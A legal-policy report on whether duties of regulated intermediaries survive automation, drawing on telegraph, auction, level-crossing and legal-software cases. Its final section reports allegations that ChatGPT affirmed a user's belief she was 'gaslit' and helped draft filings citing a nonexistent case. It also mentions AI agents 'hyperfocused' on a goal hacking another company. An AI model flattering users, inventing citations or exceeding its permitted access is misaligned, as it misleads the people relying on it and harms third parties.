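# Automated Intermediaries and the Legal Duties of the Humans They Replace

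## What regulated intermediaries do, and the duties they owe

An intermediary is a person or firm that stands between others in a transaction or a decision. A stockbroker stands between an investor and the market, a recruiter between an applicant and an employer, and a lawyer between a client and a court. Many intermediaries owe legal duties because of the work they do, and this report calls them "regulated intermediaries". Most of these duties date from a time when only people could do the work. Software now recommends shares, ranks applicants and drafts court filings, so courts and regulators have to decide whether and how the duties still apply, a problem they have faced in various forms since the telegraph.

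The law singles out intermediaries partly because their clients rely on them. People hire a broker because they cannot judge the market themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check the broker's work. Intermediaries also have information and access that their clients lack. A recruiter, for example, sees the whole pool of applicants, while each applicant sees only the result of their own application. Finally, an intermediary can often prevent harm by declining to take part. A company that wants to sell shares on the strength of false accounts needs an auditor to sign them, and an auditor who refuses may end the scheme without calling the police or going to court.

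### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The standard analysis of this power to refuse comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability that falls on private parties because they could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The usual example is an accountant held liable for a client's fraud. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* points out that these gatekeepers mostly gain nothing from the misconduct. Legislators pick them because they are well placed to prevent it, sometimes better than the government.

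That is also a reason for caution, because the law is making one person liable for another's wrong. Kraakman set four conditions for such liability, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in full in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, there must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. For example, the promoters of a fraudulent company may have spent the money before anyone sues. Second, gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent the misconduct must be missing or inadequate. No legal rule would be needed if every auditor who signed false accounts promptly lost all other clients. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered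 the burden on innocent third parties, such as honest clients who face more questions and higher fees.

Many schemes fail because the gatekeepers are unreliable. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, observed that gatekeeping, especially against intentional wrongs, depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers and find a laxer one. The wrongdoer is often the gatekeeper's own customer. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) examines the outside firms that companies hire to check their compliance with the law. The corporate insiders who choose these firms do not necessarily want a strict one, and the firms rarely face litigation, even after colossal failures, because several legal doctrines together make claims against them very hard to plead. The firms therefore have little market or legal incentive to be strict.

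The burden of detection has also caused problems, particularly online. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an early online service, escaped liability for a newsletter in one of its libraries because the court considered it a passive distributor that could not screen what others uploaded. Zittrain says the court was wrong about that. Prodigy, a rival that advertised itself as family-friendly and screened its message boards, was treated as a publisher. The service that took more care therefore faced the heavier duty, and the Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute in 1996.

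Automated screening has since become far more feasible. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield against liability, given automated monitoring and the money platforms can make from bad actors. Whether an intermediary meets Kraakman's conditions can therefore change over time, and whether the operators of AI systems meet them is disputed. The question is contested even for firms that check other companies' compliance with AI rules. A working paper that Oxford Law Blogs (2026) summarises finds these firms too unlike traditional financial gatekeepers for strict liability, and proposes transparency and governance rules instead.

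### The duties, sorted by whom they protect

Gatekeeping accounts for only some of what intermediaries owe. The rest becomes easier to follow if one asks whom each duty protects.

Two duties protect the client. The duty of care requires competent work. If a shopkeeper asks an insurance broker for flood cover, the broker must use reasonable skill to obtain it and must tell the shopkeeper if it is unavailable. The duty of loyalty forbids the intermediary from acting against the client's interests, so an estate agent selling a house may not take a secret payment from a buyer.

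Other duties protect the public, sometimes against the client's interests. A duty of screening and refusal requires a bank to establish who a new customer is and to turn away anyone it cannot identify. A duty of reporting requires the bank to tell the authorities when it suspects a customer of laundering money. Zittrain repeats Kraakman's nicknames for these roles. The "bouncer" turns away people who fail a simple test, the "whistleblower" alerts the authorities, and the "chaperone", typically a lawyer or accountant, knows the client well enough to watch and influence what the client does.

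An intermediary also owes duties to people who never hired it but whose prospects depend on it. An American lender that rejects a credit application must be ready to give the applicant its reasons. Under the duty of equal treatment, an employment agency may not leave a candidate off a shortlist because of race.

The last duty supports all the others. A securities broker must hold a licence and keep a minimum amount of capital. The licence allows a regulator to remove a bad broker from the business, and the capital gives customers some prospect of recovering their money if the firm fails.

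Automation affects these duties differently. A program may compare names against a sanctions list faster and more accurately than a clerk. It is much less clear what it would mean for a program to be loyal, though the company that sells it can have a conflict of interest.

### What automation does to the role

In the simplest case, a machine replaces a person and little else changes. A cash machine does part of a bank teller's job, but the bank still holds the deposit and owes it to the customer.

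Automation can also unbundle a role, splitting it among several parties so that none of them performs the whole regulated function. Zittrain's example is file-sharing. Early services ran through a central website that a court could hold responsible and shut down. Later peer-to-peer software let users' computers connect to one another directly, without a central party. When the company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, the judgment had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software. Zittrain expected people with grievances to turn next to the software's developers, the only identifiable party left.

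The remaining possibility is that automation passes part of the work to the user, who may not realise it. Britain's level crossings are the best example. An Act of 1845 required gates and a keeper at every public crossing. At nearly all the busy ones, the signals would not let a train through until the keeper had shut the gates against the road. By the 1960s the keepers of a single busy crossing could cost £3,500 a year, and road traffic waited three or four minutes for each passenger train. The Ministry of Transport and the railways began to install half-barriers triggered by the approaching train. Lights flashed for eight seconds, the barriers came down over the next eight, and the fastest train arrived eight seconds after that. No railway signal protected the crossing, because a fast train could not have stopped before reaching it. The Ministry's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the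 Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968), written by the barrister Brian Gibbens, concluded that the entire responsibility for preventing collisions now fell on the road user.

The level crossing at Hixon, in Staffordshire, had no keeper after July 1967. On 6 January 1968 a transporter 148 feet long, carrying a 120-ton transformer under police escort, moved on to the line at two miles an hour. The barriers, lights and bells all worked, but the transporter was too slow to clear the rails in the 24 seconds of warning they gave. An express travelling at about 75 miles an hour struck it, and eleven people died.

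The driver of such a load was supposed to telephone the signalman before crossing. A roadside sign told him to, but it combined this instruction with another about emergencies, it had no mandatory force, and neither the crew nor the two constables noticed it. The driver, B. H. Groves, told the inquiry that he had thought something in the mechanism must set the signals to stop the train, in effect doing the keeper's job.

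Officials at British Railways and the Ministry had recognised the problem of slow vehicles in 1964. They told the police and the hauliers' association about the telephone rule on the sixth page of a technical document that looked like a guide for railway engineers. In November 1966 another of the same haulier's vehicles narrowly escaped disaster at a crossing in Leominster, and British Railways sent the firm a haughty letter that left out the rule. Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* quotes the inquiry's opinion that the later accident would in all probability not have happened if the letter had included the rule.

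Gibbens found that Groves had not stopped to think, and that the principal responsibility lay with the haulier's directors, who had learned at Leominster how short the warning was and had told their drivers nothing. But he traced the accident's origin to the Ministry and British Railways. They had decided to transfer responsibility for safety from the railway to the public, so they had to make sure the public knew of the change and knew what to do. The Minister, Richard Marsh, accepted the Ministry's share of responsibility in the House of Commons, according to Hansard (1968).

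Nobody in authority concluded that the keepers should come back. Marsh reminded members that about eight people a year also died at manned crossings, although manned crossings were far more common. Gibbens recommended a longer warning and a compulsory road sign, and wanted every permit for an abnormal load to direct the driver to telephone. The Ministry had already adopted a similar condition, according to a written answer in Hansard (1968).

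The Hixon inquiry's findings do not bind courts, and Gibbens expressly left financial liability aside. But the reasoning applies quite well to intermediaries. Someone who buys shares through an app with no adviser behind it, or completes a will on a website, may be in much the same position as Groves, trusting a check that nobody performs any longer. A notice in the terms of service may help that person as little as the notice at the crossing helped Groves.

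### Whether the duty survives, what triggers it, and who bears it

When a machine takes over an intermediary's work, a court or regulator must decide whether the intermediary's duty survives, what triggers it, and who bears it.

Whether a duty survives automation depends on its purpose. A rule that two clerks must count the cash is unnecessary once a machine counts it, but the rule that the depositor must get the right money is still needed.

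The main choice in deciding what triggers a duty is between form and function. A form-based test imposes a duty based on a status, licence, label, legal structure or named technology, so a court can apply it without closely examining the work being done.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, uses "gatekeeper" for a formal status that carries duties, which differs from Kraakman's use of the word for an intermediary with the power to refuse. *Gatekeepers Beyond the DMA* (2026) argues that recent EU digital rules have attached further consequences to this status, well beyond its original purpose in competition policy and without much thought about why they should follow.

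Under a function-based test, a duty depends on what someone does or brings about, regardless of what they are called or what tools they use. A court applying this test has to look at the work itself. The Prodigy court did this when it treated an online service as a publisher because the service screened and removed messages.

That leaves the duty-bearer, the person or firm responsible for a breach of the duty. The candidates usually include the vendor, which supplies the automated system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own business. At Hixon, they also included the user.

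An AI agent cannot itself owe legal duties, although the word "agent" suggests that it can. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such programs as planning, acting and using tools to complete a task instead of just responding to a single prompt. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill about them in the US Congress in 2026. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and owes the principal duties. Software is not a person, and *Operational Agency* (2026) takes it as settled that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot form a guilty mind.

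Agency law can still help identify what may go wrong when people delegate to AI agents. Kolt (2026) uses it to identify three such problems: the agent may have information the user lacks, it exercises discretion, and its loyalty is uncertain. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that makes fast, uninterpretable decisions. If an AI agent buys the wrong shares, the customer cannot sue the software, so some person or firm has to answer for the purchase, and agency law is one of several ways to decide which.

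## Tests that look at legal form

A form-based test makes a duty depend on a formal feature of a person or a transaction. A test is form-based if the duty would disappear when that feature changed, even though the work stayed the same.

The most familiar feature is a status or registration. Anyone who runs voluntary public auctions in France must register with a regulator. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à moderniser la régulation du marché de l'art* (2022), which became law that year, lets the regulator fine an auction house up to 3% of the previous year's gross fees. It also reserves the title of *commissaire-priseur*, or auctioneer, for qualified human beings from 1 July 2026.

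A test can also rely on a label in a contract, as when a company describes itself in its terms as only a broker. Or it can look at the legal structure of a transaction: who makes the offer, who accepts it, and whether anyone acts as another person's agent.

Finally, a statute can name a technology. A Georgia law of 1887 required telegraph companies to accept messages and to transmit and deliver them with due diligence, under a penalty of $100. In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law for messages coming into the state. The law presumably would not have covered a company that passed on the same words by telephone.

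### The telegraph and the carrier's duty

Before the telegraph, somebody carried a merchant's instructions on paper. A telegraph company sent only the words, and a clerk at the far end wrote them out again. Customers still argued that the company was a "common carrier", a business that transports goods for anyone who pays. The law made common carriers pay for lost or damaged goods even if they had been careful, unless the cause was an act of God or of public enemies.

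Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, tested the argument. On 16 June 1887 he sent a telegram in a private code to William Toland, his buyer in Kansas. It contained the word "bay", which meant "I have bought", but Toland's copy read "buy". In the Morse code of the time, "a" and "u" differed by a single dot. Toland, who had instructions to buy 50,000 pounds of wool and then wait for orders, read the telegram as an order for 500,000 pounds. He bought about 300,000, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 settling with the sellers. A relay office at Brookville, Kansas, had a copy with the correct word, so the mistake arose between there and the next office, on a day of fine weather.

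The telegram had cost $1.15. Terms on the back of the form limited the company's liability to that sum unless the sender paid 50% more to have the message telegraphed back and compared with the original. Primrose had not paid for this, and he testified that he could not remember reading the terms. In *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the limit was reasonable and valid. Chief Justice Melville Fuller and Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company (1894)*.

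Justice Horace Gray, who wrote the opinion, agreed that telegraph companies, like carriers, served the public and so had to accept all customers without discrimination. But he held that they were not common carriers, basing this on the reasons for carriers' strict duty. A carrier holds the goods, so it has unusual opportunities to steal them or collude with thieves. It can find out what they are worth and charge accordingly, and if it loses them, their value is the measure of the damages.

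A telegram differed in each respect. Nobody could embezzle it. Operators had to translate it into electrical signals and back, which made mistakes especially likely. Only the sender knew how much depended on it, and the sender often could not tell the company without defeating the purpose of the message.

The Court held that Western Union was not a common carrier, but Primrose might have lost even if it had been one. Western Union could limit its liability for negligence to a reasonable extent but could not exclude it altogether. The Court judged its terms by the same standard of public policy that it applied to carriers, who could also agree a maximum value with their customers. The Court also held, as a separate ground, that a company that does not know what a coded message is about owes only the price of sending it.

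Gray's opinion contains a good argument against extending old duties to new technology. The law makes a duty strict because of particular risks, and a new service may have different risks that the old duty fits poorly. If the courts impose the duty anyway, the company becomes the insurer of transactions whose size it cannot know and must charge every customer more. The new service should therefore stay outside the old category.

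These premises are sound, but they do not support a test of form. Gray could reach his conclusion only by comparing what carriers and telegraph companies actually did, as a function-based test does. "Not a common carrier" was his name for the result. The comparison also let him consider the carrier's duties separately. Telegraph companies still owed equal service and had some liability for negligence, but they did not owe the strict duty. A test based only on whether Western Union had the status of a carrier would have imposed all of these duties or none.

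Gray's account of the risks could also be disputed. Primrose's lawyer relied on a Maine case, *Ayer v. Western Union*, in which the court said that telegraph companies had complete control of their staff and instruments. It asked why a customer should pay extra for protection against the company's own negligence. The lawyer added that a sender could not show how a mistake had happened unless the company revealed it.

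The majority answered, following an earlier Pennsylvania case, that the sender is the best judge of whether a message is worth repeating. That is reasonable as far as prevention goes, since repetition would have cost Primrose about 58 cents and would probably have exposed the error. But repetition offered very little compensation, because the terms limited liability for a repeated message to fifty times the charge, which came to less than $100. To cover a loss of $20,000, he would have needed the company's insurance, at a 2% premium of about $400.

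Gray noted that some courts had refused to apply the terms to the recipient of a telegram, who could not have agreed to terms that arrived with the message.

### The confirmation button in France

Online auctions raised a similar problem. In a saleroom, an auctioneer presents each item, takes bids and accepts the highest by bringing down a hammer. A website can do most of this without a person. French law therefore had to define which websites were auction houses, and it did so largely by legal structure.

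Under *Article L321-3 of the French Commercial code*, a firm conducts an auction if it acts as the owner's agent and offers an item online to award it to the highest bidder. The code separately covers "auction brokerage", in which nobody awards the item to the highest bidder and no third party takes part in describing it or concluding the sale. *Les ventes aux enchères en ligne* (2014), a guide by the consumer association Familles de France, gives eBay as the best-known example of a site outside the auction rules.

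The classification affects which duties apply. An auction house is responsible to both the seller and the buyer, and under *Article L321-14* it must pay the seller within two months of the sale. These rules do not cover brokerage, but a broker must tell the public clearly what kind of service it offers, and a company that fails to do so can be fined up to €75,000.

Some firms have lost in court because of this distinction. Familles de France reports that in 2009 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled against a business that had held public auctions online without the necessary approval. But a later case showed that a firm might have to change little to stay outside the rules.

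Exlinea ran Carsat, a website where motor traders bid for used cars. It arranged an inspection of each car, listed it in a catalogue, set the starting price and ran the bidding. Under a separate contract, it collected the buyer's money and paid the seller. Its terms described subscribers' purchases and sales as taking place at "public auctions". But when the bidding ended, the highest bidder could either press a button to confirm the purchase or decline it.

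France's auction regulator asked the courts to stop a company's business because it had no approval, but the regulator lost. The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest civil court, upheld the ruling that the company was a broker. The company brought buyers and sellers together and set out a procedure that led to a sale, but it did not conclude the sale itself, and the highest bidder could still decide not to buy.

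The contract referred to public auctions, but the judges based their decision on the structure of the sale, not on that wording. A company therefore could not escape the auction rules simply by calling itself a broker, but it could do so by slightly changing the structure of the sale, even if, like Exlinea, it did nearly everything that an auctioneer does. The regulator had objected to this, arguing that the button had nothing to do with whether the company was acting for the seller and that it allowed the company to get round the auction rules.

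The button had a practical effect, because a seller could no longer be sure that the highest bid would produce a sale. Avoiding a duty by changing the structure of a transaction is harder than changing a label because it usually brings some disadvantage. But here the sellers bore most of the disadvantage, while the company escaped the duty.

French law has since made this harder. A 2011 bill in the Sénat added the description of the goods to the definition, and the code now contains that wording, so a firm that describes what is for sale looks less like a broker. The code also provides that the mere need for a confirmation, of the kind the Civil Code requires for online contracts, does not affect whether a sale is an auction. This appears to rule out Exlinea's approach, although a site whose bidders really can refuse might still argue that it never awards anything. The test is therefore less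 formal than it was, since a court now has to look at more of what the firm does.

### A German buyer's right to withdraw

In Germany, a similar formal test helped the customer. On 7 September 2002 a professional jewellery trader listed a "15 carat diamond bracelet" on eBay, with a starting price of one euro. A week later the highest bid was €252.51. The buyer then discovered that the diamonds were artificial and the gold was only plating, and refused to take the bracelet or pay for it, according to the International Law Group's *Consumer Protection*. The trader sued for the price and €11 postage.

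German consumers who bought from a business at a distance generally had a right to withdraw from the contract. The statute contained an exception, tied to section 156 of the Civil Code, for contracts made "in the form of auctions". Under that section, an auction contract is formed only when the auctioneer accepts a bid, traditionally with the fall of the hammer.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), ruled for the buyer on 3 November 2004, in a judgment that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces. The court held that the trader's listing was a binding offer to whoever bid most within the week, and that the buyer's bid accepted it. The sale was therefore not an auction in law, though the judges accepted that it was one in everyday language. The trader argued that the end of the week had taken the place of the auctioneer's hammer. The court disagreed because accepting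 a bid is a declaration by a person, and the end of a time period does not count as one.

Automation had changed the legal form here without anyone trying to avoid a duty. A website that closes its sales by a timer does not need an auctioneer, so a rule that depends on the auctioneer's act no longer applies. Whether this helps or harms the customer depends on what the act triggered. In France, awarding an item to the highest bidder triggered the auctioneer's duties, so Exlinea, which made no such award, escaped them. In Germany, the fall of the hammer triggered an exemption from the consumer's right to withdraw, so a trader who sold without a hammer still owed that right. A formal test therefore tends to protect customers when it defines the exceptions to a duty, because anyone who departs from the form loses the exception.

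In the bracelet case, the judges relied on the purpose of the right to withdraw as well as on legal form. The right protects people who cannot inspect goods before they buy, which includes eBay bidders. Because form and purpose led to the same answer, the case does not settle what should happen when they conflict. The court also did not have to decide what eBay itself might owe, because the duty at issue belonged to the trader.

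The BGH's *Urteil vom 24. August 2016* (2016) confirmed that section 156 does not apply to eBay sales. By then the legislature had rewritten the exception. *Kunstversteigerungen* (Zühlsdorff, 2016) discusses the newer term, "publicly accessible auction", which depends on whether consumers can attend in person. This test is closer to the reason for the right, since people who can visit the saleroom can usually inspect the goods.

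### Fair notice

The argument from fair notice is that people must be able to find out what they owe before they act. Companies set prices, buy insurance and train staff based on the duties they find. They can check a register or read a statute that names telegraph companies, but they cannot look up what a judge will later decide their "function" was. A duty should therefore depend on features that are visible in advance.

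Belrhiti (2022), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, recalls a French legislative debate over "operator of voluntary sales", the official name for an auction business. Senator Jacky Deromedi conceded that the phrase was inelegant, but defended it because nobody had to use it in practice and it allowed the legislature to write unambiguous rules. The German judges also thought that traders had fair warning, because traders could consider the right to withdraw when deciding whether to sell on eBay, whose terms already told them to inform consumers of that right.

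The principle is right, especially where a breach leads to a fine, but it rests on the weak premise that form is always visible in advance. Exlinea and the regulator disagreed about the form of a single website until the Cour de cassation decided it, and the appeal judges blamed some of the confusion on the site's wording. The German trader believed that a timer could replace the fall of an auctioneer's hammer. A functional rule can be clearer than the formal test in either case. If the law required whoever collects a buyer's money to pass it to the seller within two months, a company could tell whether the rule applied to it without working out what legally counts as an auction.

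Customers also need notice. A motor trader who read Exlinea's contract would have expected a public auction, with whatever legal protection comes with one. And a company that knew about a duty and chose its structure to avoid it has little ground to complain of unfair surprise.

### Leaving it to the legislature

Defenders of form also argue that judges should leave a new service outside an old duty until the legislature extends the duty to it. A new duty shifts a burden from one group to another, and choosing who bears it is a political decision. An elected legislature can consult everyone affected and can settle details such as the size of a penalty. A court hears from the parties to one dispute, and its ruling applies to things they have already done. Justice Antonin Scalia took this position in his 2014 dissent about Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television. A similar concern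 about authority lay behind a federal court's 2024 decision to vacate the US Securities and Exchange Commission's dealer rule.

The argument is strongest in the bracelet case, because the German parliament had considered the question. The government's draft would have excluded every auction contract from the new law on distance selling. A parliamentary committee narrowed the exception to auctions with a hammer, and noted that most "so-called internet auctions" were not auctions in the legal sense. The trader asked the court to extend the exception by analogy, but the court refused because the legislature had not left a gap by accident. Georgia's telegraph law is another good example, because the legislature chose the standard of care and set the amount of the penalty, which a court would have found difficult to do.

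The argument is much weaker where the legislature has not considered the question. Its silence does not settle who ought to bear a loss, and the customer usually ends up bearing it. Western Union made an extreme version of the argument in the *Call Publishing* case of 1901, which concerned its rates. It maintained that no federal statute covered the matter at the time, that there was no federal common law, and that the states had no power over interstate business. So, it argued, no law governed its rates. The Supreme Court called this "startling" in its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and applied the common law.

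Legislatures are also slow, even when they broadly agree. The profession wanted the French reform of auction regulation, and Belrhiti reports that the two chambers had only minor differences by the end. The bill still took three years, from February 2019 to February 2022, partly because of the pandemic. A website can change how its sales close much faster than that, so a court will often have to classify a new structure under a statute whose drafters did not anticipate it.

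## Roles reserved for licensed people

The French rule about auctioneers reserves a title. In many professions, the law reserves the work itself, so that only a licensed human may prescribe a drug or represent a client in court. These rules combine a formal test with a functional one. The formal test is whether someone holds a licence, which can be checked in a register. But the law must also describe the work that requires the licence, and it usually does so by function, in phrases such as "the practice of law". Once software could draft a will, courts had to decide whether that phrase covered what the software did.

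### What a licence adds

Anyone who gives careless advice for money may have to pay damages. Licensing adds further protection. Doctors and lawyers must train for years and pass examinations before they can practise, and a professional board can later restrict their work or end their careers, even if no patient or client has sued. Insurance can pay damages but cannot restore a career, so professionals have a personal reason to take care and to refuse improper requests from clients or employers.

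These safeguards do not transfer easily to software. A program may pass the examination, but it has no livelihood to lose. The company that sells it has something to lose, but it can usually withdraw one faulty product and go on selling others.

Protecting clients is an old reason for licensing. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) describes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court said the restriction protected clients from unskilled pretenders. But lawyers also stood to gain, particularly once corporations began competing with them for transactional and clerical work in the late 1800s. People who cannot afford a lawyer gain little from such a restriction, because it bars anyone else from helping them. In the subtitle of *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market*,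 Fischer asks whether such rules protect consumers or a "legal cartel".

Reserving a role for licensed people is also a crude rule when a machine does the work, because software cannot hold a licence. If the software's work counts as the practice of law, the usual result is a ban. If it doesn't, customers get none of the profession's protections. Either way, customers don't get a program whose seller owes them what a lawyer would.

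### Quicken Family Lawyer

The first important software case came from Texas. Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, which offered wills, leases, employment agreements and dozens of other documents. It asked users questions and adapted the document to their answers. Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared in the program as a guide.

Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* describes a Texas committee of six lawyers and three lay members that enforced the state's ban on practising law without a licence. The statute covered any service that required legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will whose legal effect had to be carefully determined. Parsons argued that practising law required personal contact between a lawyer and a client, and that it had only published something like a book of forms.

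*Texas Judge Bans Law Software* (Oakes, 1999) reports that Judge Barefoot Sanders of the federal district court in Dallas ruled against Parsons on 22 January 1999 and barred it from distributing further copies of its legal software. Sanders found nothing in the statute that required personal contact. He found that no single feature of the program necessarily amounted to practising law, but that together the features went beyond a book of forms with instructions. The program changed the document to suit the user, and its packaging and presentation encouraged people to rely on the result.

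Within months, the Texas legislature amended the statute so that selling books, forms or software is not the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The federal appeals court then vacated the judgment against Parsons.

The legislature settled the question far faster than the French parliament reformed its auction rules. Its amendment replaced a ban with only a disclaimer requirement, and Quicken Family Lawyer had already displayed a similar notice when a user first opened it. The amendment did not require anyone to check that the wills were valid. It made legal documents cheaper but left users with much of the risk that a document was wrong.

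### A bankruptcy website

Jayson Reynoso, a debtor in California, paid to use the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine, a website. He typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a complete set of forms for him to file. The site belonged to Frankfort Digital Services, whose owner, Henry Ihejirika, was not a lawyer. The site described the software as an expert system and compared its service to that of a top-notch bankruptcy lawyer.

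American bankruptcy law allows people who are not lawyers to prepare bankruptcy documents for money. These "bankruptcy petition preparers" must sign the documents and give identifying details, so that the court knows who produced them. Frankfort, which sold bankruptcy software, had done neither. In *In re Jayson Reynoso*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a software seller could be a preparer. Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) reasoned that the company had charged for turning a customer's answers into completed forms. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer* notes that the court upheld the fines against Frankfort.

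The court also held that Frankfort had practised law without a licence. Its software determined where Reynoso's information belonged, selected which of his property to claim as exempt from creditors, and supplied the legal citations. Fletcher considered this personal advice even though a program had produced it. But she limited the ruling to the facts of the case, including the boasts of expertise on Frankfort's site, and left open whether software alone could amount to legal practice.

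The ruling about petition preparers is the more useful part of the case. It imposed a duty on a company whose staff had never looked at the customer's documents, without treating the company as a law firm. If Congress had provided only for lawyers and amateurs, the court could have banned the service or left it alone, but could not have required the seller to put its name on the work.

### Work that a machine could do

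The next case was about overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. He earned $25 an hour and often worked more than 40 hours a week, with no higher rate for the extra hours. Federal law denies overtime to lawyers practising law, so Lola argued that he was not practising it. According to the ABA Journal, he said he looked for search terms, sorted documents into categories other people had chosen, and drew boxes around text for redaction.

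The district judge, Richard Sullivan, dismissed the case in 2014. He called such tasks "the bread and butter of much legal practice", according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Law Firm Skadden May Be Required to Pay Overtime* (2015). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015). Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote that practising law in North Carolina required at least some legal judgment, and that Lola had described services "that a machine could have provided".

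That phrase carries limited authority, although commentators have emphasized it. The court had to assume that Lola's account was true because the case had not reached the evidence stage, and its order did not set a binding precedent. Courthouse News reports that the parties had agreed at oral argument on the broader principle that someone who does only what a machine could do entirely is not practising law, so nobody argued against it.

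A similar case, *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP* (Abrams, 2015), ended differently once a judge had evidence about the work. The judge conceded that many lawyers' tasks are repetitive and banal, but found that William Henig had used enough legal judgment in reviewing documents to be practising law. Henig therefore had no right to overtime.

### The German contract generator

Smartlaw, a service of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, produced contracts much as Quicken Family Lawyer did. *Ist ein digitaler Vertragsdokumentengenerator zulässig?* (2021) describes how customers answered mostly multiple-choice questions and the software assembled a draft from stored clauses. The Hamburg bar sued. German law reserves "legal services" for licensed people, and defines them as activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case.

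The BGH ruled for the publisher on 9 September 2021. The bar's own statement, Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), gives as the main reason that the algorithm guiding the customer was not acting in a specific matter of the customer's. The publisher had written its questions and clauses in advance for typical situations. The court compared the result to a form book and thought customers would not expect anyone to examine their own case.

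This is close to the argument that Parsons lost in Texas. Sanders looked at the document the program had fitted to the customer's answers, while the German judges looked at the publisher's work, which was complete before the customer arrived. Both descriptions are accurate, but the judges differed on which one the law should use. The German approach suits a simple lease, where a user has few choices and can see what they mean. It is less convincing for a complex contract, because a customer who needs advice may not know which answers are important.

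### When judgment defines the profession

*Lola* and Smartlaw raise the problem that, if practising law means exercising a lawyer's judgment on a client's affairs, nobody practises law when a machine produces the contract. The duties that come with legal practice then disappear, though the customer has the same need for a sound contract. After losing its case, the Hamburg bar was concerned that the protection against unqualified legal services would be empty if anyone could draft complex contracts as long as they automated the work (Betriebs-Berater, 2021). Taken literally, the principle in *Lola* shrinks the legal profession every time software improves. Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) examined what it could do to lawyers' monopoly over legal work.

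One reply is that the principle rests on an outdated assumption. In 2015, a machine's ability to do a task was good evidence that the task needed no judgment, because machines could sort documents but could not advise a client. AI systems now draft complete legal briefs. If a machine can do work that requires judgment from a person, its ability to do a task no longer shows that the task is mechanical. *Lola* may therefore have been right about document sorting and still be no guide to what a chatbot does.

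Another reply is that people made the judgments earlier, when they designed the software. Somebody at Frankfort decided how the software would choose a debtor's exemptions, and somebody at Parsons decided which clauses would follow from which answers, so each company exercised judgment through its program. This argument works well for software that follows fixed rules, but less well for a language model, whose developers do not decide in advance what it will tell a particular tenant about a lease. But the reasoning in Smartlaw does not clearly help those developers. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* points out that the decision concerned a pre-programmed generator. A chatbot that reads a customer's letters and recommends a response is much harder to compare to a form book.

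A court could also look only at what the customer received, and treat advice about a person's own situation as legal advice whoever or whatever produced it. Reserving the role for licensed people would then ban such advice from any unlicensed source, even when the advice is good and the person has no alternative. The law has also never reserved all legal judgment for lawyers. Spahn describes a 1994 opinion in which the Virginia bar allowed a non-lawyer to give legal advice to a company and call herself its "general counsel". The rules mainly protect outside clients, who buy advice and cannot easily assess it.

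The most practical reply is to let unlicensed sellers do reserved work but still require them to identify themselves, take reasonable care and keep customers' information confidential. The bankruptcy statute did this on a small scale for petition preparers. But a legislature has to decide which duties to keep, and the Texas legislature kept only a duty to print a disclaimer.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

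An American case raises the same issue for a general-purpose chatbot. Kalish sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT replied that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon Life, used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. One cited a case that did not exist.

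Nippon Life sued OpenAI in the federal district court for northern Illinois. It claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practised law without a licence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in October 2026.

Much of the argument so far is about intent. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the conversations through its monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's account of AI agents hacking another company, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on a goal. These arguments don't quite settle the licensing claim, which depends on whether a company practises law when a customer uses its product to write a brief.

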